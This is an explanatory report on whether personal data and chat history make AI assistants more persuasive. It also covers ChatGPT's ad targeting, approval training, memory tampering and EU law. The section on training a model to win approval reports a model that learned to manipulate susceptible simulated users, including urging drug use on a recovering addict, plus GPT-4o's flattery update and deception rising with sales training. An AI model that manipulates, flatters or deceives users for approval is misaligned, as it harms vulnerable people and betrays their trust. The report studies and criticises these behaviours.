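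These researchers assigned the rankings at random, regardless of who was searching, so their results concern generic search (S0). Chat isn't necessarily more persuasive than generic search. In Leung and Urminsky's nuclear energy experiments, one-sided Google searches left the two groups' opinions further apart than ChatGPT's answers did.

### What personal data added in the largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, before and after chatting with a model for nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

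The researchers randomly decided which conversations would use information about the participant. They tried three ways of using it:

1. **In the instructions.** The model received the person's starting rating and their written explanation of it.
2. **In the training examples.** The researchers trained models further on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. About half of the examples included the person's starting view, their reasons and nine other details, such as age, education, party and how much they trusted AI.
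3. **In the choice of replies.** At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. In half of the conversations, this second model also had the personal information.

Without personal data, a conversation moved people 8.5 points towards the model's position. Personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), making the models about 5% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' separate estimates for each method and type of model ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points, so no way of using the data worked much better than the others.

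Several changes that required no personal data had larger effects:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal data | 0.43 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a fixed message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
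| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

In the open models, training for persuasion clearly increased persuasiveness more than personal data did. In the commercial models, it added 0.63 points (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.05), which overlaps with the interval for personal data. But developers had already trained those models themselves, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o indicates how much that earlier training can affect persuasiveness.

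The advantage of conversation, 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, comes from the format rather than from personalization, because a chatbot doesn't need a profile to answer an objection that someone has just raised. Personal data may have added so little because, after one or two messages, a model without a profile already has much of the information that participants gave in the survey.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In two American experiments in 2024 with 3,681 people in total, GPT-4 argued about immigration and schools using a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, or one of two kinds of conversation. Each approach shifted people's views by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

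The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of two points or more. If conversation had improved on their generic message by 41% to 52%, the gain would in most cases have been between one and two points, which they could easily have missed. A gain of 0.43 points from tailoring would have been even harder to detect.

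A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. But AISI cautions that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and it's unclear whether people would choose to have them outside a paid study.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

The best-known evidence that tailoring is powerful comes from a debating experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate for ten minutes against another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then compared how likely people were to end up agreeing more with their opponent, using debates between two people without personal data as the baseline:

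| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement |
|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7%, not significant |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9%, not significant |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% |

An 81.2% increase turns even odds into odds of 1.812 to 1, so when GPT-4 with data and a human without data were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

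The result attracted a lot of attention even before the paper came out in a journal. In EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, Robert West, one of the researchers, described linking such a model to people's Facebook likes as "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", referring to the consultancy accused of using Facebook data to target voters.

But the 81.2% figure compares an AI that has personal data with a human who doesn't, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the opponent being an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of tailoring. Dividing the odds ratio with the data (1.812) by the one without it (1.219) gives about 1.49, so the data raised the odds by roughly 49%.

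The 2025 paper called this difference statistically significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported an increase of 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). At that estimate, GPT-4 with data would be the more persuasive of the two about 60% of the time, but the results are consistent with any figure from 49% to 69%.

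The corrected result is inconclusive. The best estimate of the effect is large, but with about 150 debates in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large effect from none. People who still cite the experiment as proof that personal data makes GPT-4 more persuasive are relying on a comparison with humans.

Voter experiments by Lin and co-authors show that leaving out an untailored AI for comparison can be misleading. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) report in *Personalized to Persuade* that in the first three experiments, every participant talked to a chatbot that tailored its answers to their political preferences. When Lin and co-authors later analyzed which tactics had worked, personalization appeared to be the most effective. In a fourth experiment, they added a group that received untailored answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

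### Choosing stocks and paying for flood barriers

In June 2026 ChatGPT gained a personal finance feature that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". The most striking evidence for tailoring comes from an experiment on this kind of advice, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*

The 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The stocks were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any ranking was defensible. They also decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for, regardless of what would suit the participant.

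For half of the participants, the AI tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values. The recommendation, evidence and order of the argument stayed the same. Of the people given tailored arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those given generic ones, a difference of about 29 people out of 120. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

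The researchers separately varied whether the AI's manner of speaking matched the participant's personality. Participants noticed the match, but it did not reliably change their rankings. The link between the arguments and their own circumstances did sway them.

People who got tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so a company that tracked only user satisfaction would miss the effect. The experiment is also a fairly close model of targeted manipulation, because the AI's recommendation was fixed in advance.

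Yazan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a study of 407 people. Participants read about a fictional city that was considering a flood barrier, where experts wanted to set aside money for the barrier's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some explained them with analogies from the participant's job, field of study or hobbies. Some were also warm, with greetings, praise and emojis.

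The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either tailoring or warmth alone made it less persuasive, while adding both left it about as persuasive as the neutral version. In every group, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, and tailoring had no detectable effect on that decision.

Both studies used the word "tailored" for the AI's arguments, but they tailored them in very different ways. The investment study used people's values, which bear directly on how much risk they should take. The flood barrier study used unrelated details such as a love of chess, and an assistant that announces it will explain things based on someone's background in chess may simply be annoying. Companies usually tailor answers for the same reason these assistants did, to make them clearer or more relevant, and the flood barrier result shows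 that this can backfire.

### Tailored messages without a conversation

Studies of single written messages disagree in much the same way. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more influential than generic ones.

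Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts reached the opposite result the same year. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's political messages persuaded people, but tailored messages had no advantage over untailored ones. Using more personal attributes, up to nine, did not make them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that the best case for a policy may rest on points that appeal to almost everyone. Another possibility is that GPT-4 misjudged what particular groups believe, and a model that understood them better might persuade more effectively with the same data.

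Teeny and Matz objected that the study did not rule out that AI can make personalized persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed and noted that they had called their result a likely lower bound because they had tested only one model with one set of instructions. The later experiment with 19 models partly answers that concern. It used newer models and more elaborate methods, and found an effect, though a very small one.

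*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations in two experiments with 1,300 people in total. Participants saw six social media posts from cancer charities and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 or human writers had tailored some posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Others were generic, and some were deliberately tailored to a very different person, so an older religious conservative might see an appeal aimed at young secular liberals.

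Tailoring arguments to correct information about a person made the AI more persuasive only in the second experiment, while tailoring them to false information made it less persuasive in the first. The donated ChatGPT records suggest that some of what assistants with memory store is wrong, so an assistant that argued from a mistaken note could be less persuasive than one with no notes.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (a standardized difference of 0.02). Only one estimate, from the GPT-4 debates, involved personalization. The meta-analysis shows that AI can match human persuaders without personal data, but it does not settle the disagreement about tailoring because it does not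 compare tailored AI with untailored AI.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A persuasive AI can also do good. Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 talk to 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. The model addressed the particular theory each person believed and reduced their confidence in it by about 20% on average. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the effect was still present ten days and two months later.

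People described their beliefs for that conversation, so this result counts as an effect of the chat format under the rule that the present session is wording. Researchers often cite it as a success for personalization, which it is in the everyday sense of the word. The comparison group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, so the experiment can't show how well a standard rebuttal of the same theory would have worked. It does show how much a chatbot can achieve without memory, by responding to what a person tells it at the time.

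The ability to rebut someone's exact reasons is as useful for spreading a conspiracy theory as for countering one. A ban on tailoring would also prevent the beneficial use, and both good and bad actors would still have everything people reveal during a conversation.

### Why the experiments disagree

These are the main experiments that compared a tailored AI with an untailored one:

| Experiment | People | What the AI knew | Effect of tailoring |
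|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Starting view, reasons, demographic and political details | +0.43 points out of 100 |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | Personal traits and beliefs | No clear difference |
| Caffier and colleagues | 1,300 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Gain in one of two experiments |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic and political facts | +48.7% in odds, not significant |
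| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Job or field of study, hobbies | Less persuasive, unless also warm |
| Rahman and colleagues | 240 | Demographic details and values | Reconsideration up from 35.0% to 59.2% |

Topic may explain some of the differences, but it can't explain all of them. People may hold political views too firmly for a few personal details to matter, and be more open to advice about their own lives. Rahman and colleagues mention a review of 57 studies of printed health materials in which tailoring helped to change people's behaviour. But tailoring made the assistant less persuasive about the flood barrier, a new subject on which nobody had a fixed opinion.

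The kind of data probably matters more. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to someone's age or party shouldn't work if that person cares little about that trait, and that tailoring to personality or moral values is more promising. The stock experiment fits this argument, but the largest political experiment fits it less well, because its models also had people's own explanations of their views, which should be more useful than demographics. Those explanations may have added little because participants could give the same reasons in the chat.

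In one very small experiment, a chatbot received data that people would not normally put into words. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with the chatbot in virtual reality while a headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations in which it received these signals and 26% of those in which it did not. But when the chatbot had the signals, it was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. It may have been more persuasive because it was more assertive. An experiment with a false heart-rate signal and the same instruction would help to show whether the real signals made a difference.

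Similar effects can also look very different depending on what a study measures. The political experiments measured average opinion on a scale, while the stock experiment recorded whether people changed a ranking of nearly equal options. Suppose 100 people each give two stocks a score out of 100, and 50 of them score the two within two points of each other, with 25 preferring each stock. If an AI raises everyone's score for the first stock by three points, the 25 people who slightly preferred the second will switch. Stock rankings may therefore be easy to shift even if tailoring has only a modest effect on what people think.

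Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict between findings on political persuasion. The estimate of 0.43 points comes from more than 91,000 conversations and has a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so an otherwise identical experiment with about 900 would have a margin of around 2.1 points. It would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.43, and any significant benefit it did find would be at least 2.1 points, about five times as large. When journals and reporters favour striking results, small experiments can make the effect look large even if all the researchers are honest.

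This is a reason for caution about the stock experiment, which had only 120 people on each side of the comparison. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, and even the low end of the confidence interval is a real increase in the odds, so tailoring probably did influence those participants. But a larger replication could easily find a smaller effect.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* points out that a persuader who has personal data can always ignore it, so the best possible tailored message is at least as persuasive as the best generic one. Experiments therefore can't prove that tailoring never helps, but they can measure how much a particular method adds. On political opinions, the methods tried so far have added little.

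### What a small average can hide

An average gain of about 0.4 points could mean that tailoring moves everyone by 0.4 points, which hardly anybody would notice. It could also mean that 2% of people move by 20 points and the other 98% don't move at all:

0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.4

If a product had 100 million users, two million of them would change their opinions substantially under the second pattern. The average shift would also be 0.4 points if tailoring moved 3% of people 20 points towards the AI's position and another 1% 20 points away from it.

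Researchers could look for an effect concentrated in a few people by measuring how widely responses vary, but the change would be small. If responses normally have a standard deviation of 20 points, moving a random 2% of people by 20 points would raise the standard deviation only to about 20.2. The effect would be easier to detect if researchers predicted who is susceptible and tested those people separately. In the stock experiment, people with less investment expertise seemed more susceptible to the AI, though this analysis was exploratory.

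Hackenburg and colleagues think their result is evidence against large hidden differences in which arguments persuade people. Tailoring can work only if different people respond to different arguments, so a small benefit suggests that people respond to much the same ones. This reading is sensible, but it assumes that the models were good at matching arguments to people. If they were bad at it, they would gain little from personal data even if people differed a lot.

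There is also some evidence that an AI could learn to target susceptible people, since the small model trained on approval from simulated users singled out the few who were easy to exploit. The political experiments have not shown this in real people, but a small average effect doesn't rule out a large effect on a few of them.

### No test with months of real chat history

No published experiment appears to have given an AI months of someone's real conversations and measured whether it became better at persuading that person. In the experiments described here, the personal data came from short questionnaires or, in one case, a headset. The sycophancy experiment came closer, using chats collected from students over two weeks, but it measured how much models agreed with people, not whether they changed anyone's mind. The five-day trial used real memory but made no attempt to move participants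 towards a chosen position.

A long history could be more useful to a persuader than a questionnaire. It may show which arguments a person has accepted before, whom they trust, and when they are tired or upset. It may also contain so much irrelevant detail that the model uses the wrong parts, as models often did in the tests of irrelevant preferences. The existing results don't show which effect would matter more.

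Researchers could test whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive by recruiting people willing to share their chat histories and randomly assigning each person to an AI given no personal data, their answers to a short questionnaire, their own history or a stranger's. All four versions would need the same instruction to persuade, so that only the data differed. The stranger's history would show whether any gain came from knowing the person or just from having personal material in the input. Another group could read ordinary search results on the same subject, to provide the comparison with search that the chat experiments lack.

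The main obstacle is sample size. Karnam and colleagues received donated ChatGPT histories from 300 people. Judging by the precision of the largest political experiment, that many participants would give a good chance of detecting a difference of about five points between two groups, but detecting a one-point difference would take around 8,000. Fewer would be needed if each person discussed several topics, or if the study used decisions on which people are nearly undecided. The topics would also have to be harmless, since it would be unethical to test whether an AI can use someone's private history to talk them into a bad loan or out of a marriage.

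## Who could use a user's profile to steer them

Advertisers already benefit from the personal information ChatGPT collects, because OpenAI uses past chats and memory to choose many of the ads users see. The evidence on other ways to steer users is thinner. Developers who train a model to win approval could teach it to exploit people who are easy to please, but researchers have shown this only with simulated users. Outsiders can also try to tamper with an assistant's memory or inputs.

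An ad that exploits a man's job loss to sell him an expensive course would be targeted manipulation, but matching an ad to someone's interests is not manipulation in itself.

### How ChatGPT selects ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that they had reached 63 countries by September. As of October, they had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

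Only adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads, which appear below ChatGPT's answers. The selection works roughly like this:

1. The ad system interprets the conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that it turns the context into search queries and embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and looks for matching ads. A specially trained language model also reads the chat and nominates ads.
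2. The system estimates how relevant each ad is. It considers the ad's text, the page it links to and "context hints", in which advertisers describe the conversations that would suit their product. If the user has ads personalization switched on, it also considers signals from the rest of their ChatGPT activity.
3. The remaining ads compete in what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, so a relevant ad can beat a higher bid.

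In the usual version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a woman asks how to get fit. A gym bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5, so its score is 2.0. A firm that sells running pushchairs bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3, so its score is 1.5. The gym wins and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or $3.00. If ChatGPT remembers that she has a new baby, the pushchair ad's relevance might rise to 0.45 and its score to 2.25. The pushchair firm then wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.45, or $4.44. In this invented example, remembering one fact raises OpenAI's revenue per click by almost half. She may well prefer the pushchair ad, but OpenAI also has a financial reason to remember that she has a baby.

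OpenAI uses less information about people in Europe. According to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, personalized ads are not yet available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

| What can influence the choice of ad | Where personalized ads are available and switched on | European Economic Area and Switzerland, for now |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Yes | Yes |
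| General location | Yes | Yes |
| Ads the user has hidden or clicked on | Yes | No |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, unless the user turns this off | No |
| Advertisers' customer lists | Yes | OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid them |

*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version in which ads draw on people's activity only if they opt in. This is close to the comparison between C0 and C1. If OpenAI introduced personalized ads in Europe to randomly chosen users first, it could measure whether using their data leads people to buy more things they later regret. Comparing Europeans with Americans would be much less informative because the two groups differ in many other ways.

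Memory can also influence ads indirectly. OpenAI says its ad system can use "personalized model responses" when personalization is on. If ChatGPT remembers the baby and mentions it in an answer, the ad system could then use that fact.

OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. But this rule covers where an ad appears, so it would not by itself stop the system from using a remembered illness to choose an ad while someone is planning a holiday. There is no evidence showing whether that happens. The rules are also still changing. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August, when some health and finance companies became eligible to advertise.

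Ad matching is still quite crude. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports a study by the marketing software firm SE Ranking in which about one ad in seven was unrelated to the conversation.

### Whether ads influence the answers

OpenAI has said since the launch that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads run on separate systems, and ChatGPT has no access to them unless a user shares one. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, not chats or memories.

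The SE Ranking study offers a partial check. ChatGPT's answer cited the company whose ad appeared beneath it in 3.63% of cases, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. One would expect a low figure if the ad and answer systems are separate, but the study would also need to measure how often ChatGPT cited the same companies when they weren't advertising. A company with a good product might deserve a citation, and Google's higher figure could mean that its advertisers are better known.

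A stronger test would be to ask the same shopping questions many times before and after a company starts to advertise, with similar companies that never advertise as a comparison. If answers began to favour the new advertiser, that would be evidence against OpenAI's claim. If they did not, the result would apply only to the current product, since a company that depends increasingly on advertising could change its policy.

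An advertiser can also take advantage of an answer without changing it. If a man who has just lost his job asks about his prospects, ChatGPT may truthfully tell him that his field is shrinking. An ad for a costly retraining course would then reach him while he is anxious and ready to act.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, a format now being tested that lets someone who clicks on an ad chat with an agent paid for by the business. In the largest persuasion experiment, holding a conversation increased persuasion far more than using personal data did. An agent that can answer every objection to the retraining course may therefore be more concerning than the data used to pick the ad. The business sees only what the user sends it directly, but people may tell a friendly sales agent a great deal.

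### Customer lists, search ads and Meta

An advertiser can also use its own data to target people. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* describes how a business uploads its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. The business can then show an ad only to those people, hide it from them, or multiply its maximum bid for them by a factor of between 0.1 and 10.

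To target people this way, an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users, and it can't see who they are. It also can't use exclusions to shrink a targeted list below that number. These limits make it hard to single out an individual, but they don't prevent an advertiser from targeting a vulnerable group. For example, a firm that sells retraining courses could upload a list of 40,000 people who downloaded its guide to coping with redundancy, and write a context hint about career changes. The system could then use the list to find people who have probably lost a job, and use their conversations to show them the ad when they are worrying about it.

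This kind of targeting predates its use in chat. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds custom-audience targeting to ChatGPT Ads with minimum of 25,000 users* (2026) notes that Google and Meta use the same method, and PPC Land adds that Meta built it into Facebook's ad platform years ago. More outside data may also reach ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026), in *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*, relays a report that LiveRamp, which helps companies match their customer records with those of other firms, is expanding its work with OpenAI.

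Search ads also respond to what someone wants at that moment, and they can be predatory without any profile. A search for "loan with bad credit today" is enough for an unscrupulous lender to target the person who typed it. People explain more in chat. OpenAI tells advertisers that ChatGPT users describe their goals, priorities and constraints, whereas search users enter a few keywords. Most of this detail comes from the current session, so ads can be better targeted in chat than in search even without stored data.

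In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize both ads and posts on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the EU, Britain or South Korea. In Meta's own example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups and ads for boots. Something a person said in a private chat can therefore affect what they see in a feed for weeks, whereas OpenAI says the information it uses to choose ads stays within ChatGPT. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose ads.

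All this targeting is documented practice, but no one has proven that it harms people more than ordinary search advertising does. An advertiser pays for clicks or sales, and a well-chosen ad can produce both without anyone regretting the purchase.

### Whether people notice an ad inside an answer

OpenAI keeps ads outside the answer, but another company could mix the two. Brian Tang and Kang Shin of the University of Michigan tested a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies. They had 179 people use a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People found the ads hard to spot and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. After learning about the ads, many considered them manipulative. Tang and Shin report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) that many participants felt the AI had influenced their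 decisions.

The experiment shows that a hidden ad can work in chat, but not how much user data contributes. Both versions with ads tailored the ads to the user, so an untailored recommendation in the same friendly paragraph might have been just as hard to notice. People's accounts of what influenced them are also unreliable, particularly when they have just learned that someone was trying to sell them something.

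Search companies have less room to do this. They can make an ad's label less noticeable or move the ad higher up the page, but they can't easily insert a product into an article on somebody else's website. An assistant writes the whole answer, so a paid sentence can look just like an unpaid one. This difference is mostly part of the format effect.

### Training a model to win approval

A developer that sells no ads could still build a manipulative assistant, because companies improve their models partly by rewarding answers that people like, and a model can learn to get that reward in ways nobody intended.

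In a 2024 experiment by Marcus Williams and his co-authors, a small model learned to single out the simulated users who were easy to exploit. In one setting, it played a therapist and learned to encourage drug use in a recovering addict who responded well to encouragement.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training can produce this pattern. Suppose an honest answer wins approval from 60% of all users. A manipulative answer wins approval from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of the others. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average approval is:

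- always honest: 0.60
- always manipulative: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.214
- manipulative only with susceptible users: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.606

Training for approval would quickly eliminate a model that manipulated everyone, but would slightly favour one that targeted the right people. A developer watching average approval would probably not notice a gain of only 0.006.

The model also has to recognize who is susceptible. If it thinks that a user is susceptible with probability p, manipulation pays when

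0.90p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.60

which means p must be above about 0.57. A single ordinary message might not justify that much confidence, while a year of notes about someone's loneliness and need for reassurance might. Memory could therefore make targeted manipulation possible where a model without it would find honesty the better strategy. In the 2024 experiment, though, the model found its cues in the text of the conversation, so the result doesn't show that memory is necessary.

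Williams and his co-authors also tried to prevent the problem by adding safety training and having another model filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler.

That model was small and its users were artificial, but a milder version of the problem soon affected real people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company later said a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. It also said memory sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

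The update made the assistant flatter users in general, and nobody showed that it singled out vulnerable ones. It is good evidence that user approval can distort a commercial assistant's behavior, but only weak evidence that commercial assistants learn whom to exploit. Newer work suggests that sales create the same pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences, and a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. They did not study what the models would do with profiles of individual customers.

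Search engines can also learn from clicks, and a sensational page may rank higher because people click on it. But rewarding clicks only changes the ranking of existing pages, whereas a chat assistant can learn new wording and, if it has a profile, learn which wording works on which kind of person. OpenAI says it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. That is somewhat reassuring, but the 2024 experiment used a different target, user approval.

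### Tampering by outsiders

Outsiders have also tried to plant entries in assistants' memories, much as they once manipulated search rankings. A planted entry affects one user rather than everyone who runs the same search, but it can keep influencing the assistant's answers until the user deletes it.

It is often simpler to influence the sources an assistant reads. In October 2026 the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about close races for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 of the answers, about half, cited a network of websites that looked like local newspapers but promoted Democratic candidates. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and credited him with the most detailed plan. Its source, the Kalamazoo Beacon,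 had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the network.

The people behind those sites did not need to know anything about the voters. A search engine could have listed the same pages, but a reader would have seen the newspaper's unfamiliar name before reading its claims. ChatGPT turned the claims into its own comparison of the candidates and named the source only in a citation.

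A thief or a controlling partner who gets into someone's account could also read what the assistant has stored, which is easier to exploit than a search history.

### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. An AI system may not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also may not exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

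The bans cover a system's effects as well as its aims, so a company could break them even if nobody intended its model to learn to exploit people. But the threshold of significant harm excludes many cases. An assistant that used a man's fear about his redundancy to sell him a course costing most of his savings might be illegal, while one that used the same fear to sell him a cheap e-book probably would not be. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

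The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, prohibits online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data such as health or religion, and from using profiling to target ads at children. But the DSA addresses these prohibitions to platforms and treats search engines as a separate category.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. This category carries extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet them, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

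| EU rule | Facebook's feed | Google Search | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation by AI (AI Act) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| No ads based on sensitive profiles (DSA) | Applies | Not by its wording | Probably not |
| No profiling of children for ads (DSA) | Applies | Not by its wording | Probably not |
| Duty to assess and reduce major risks (DSA) | Applies | Applies | By January 2027 |
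| Public archive of ads (DSA) | Applies | Applies | By January 2027 |
| Option of recommendations without profiling (DSA) | Applies | Applies | By January 2027, but unclear for written answers |

The gaps in the table are less serious than they look because the GDPR applies to all three systems and usually requires explicit consent for using sensitive data. OpenAI also doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to children, though this is a company policy, which is much easier for the company to change than a law.

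Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT is covered by the EU's designation of it as a search engine. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there. But they read the decision as not separating ChatGPT's functions, and think the chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

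Under the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT cites a website about depression, but not how ChatGPT talks to a depressed person for three hours without searching the web. The second case is much closer to the harms that worry critics of chatbot memory, so the broad reading fits the purpose of the law better. The Commission has not yet settled which reading applies.

Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment, let approved researchers request internal data, and publish an archive of its ads. The archive must show whether an advertiser targeted particular groups and the main criteria it used. As long as OpenAI offers no personalized ads in Europe, however, the archive will mostly contain ads chosen based on the current conversation, and outsiders will learn little from it about ads outside Europe that draw on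 memory.
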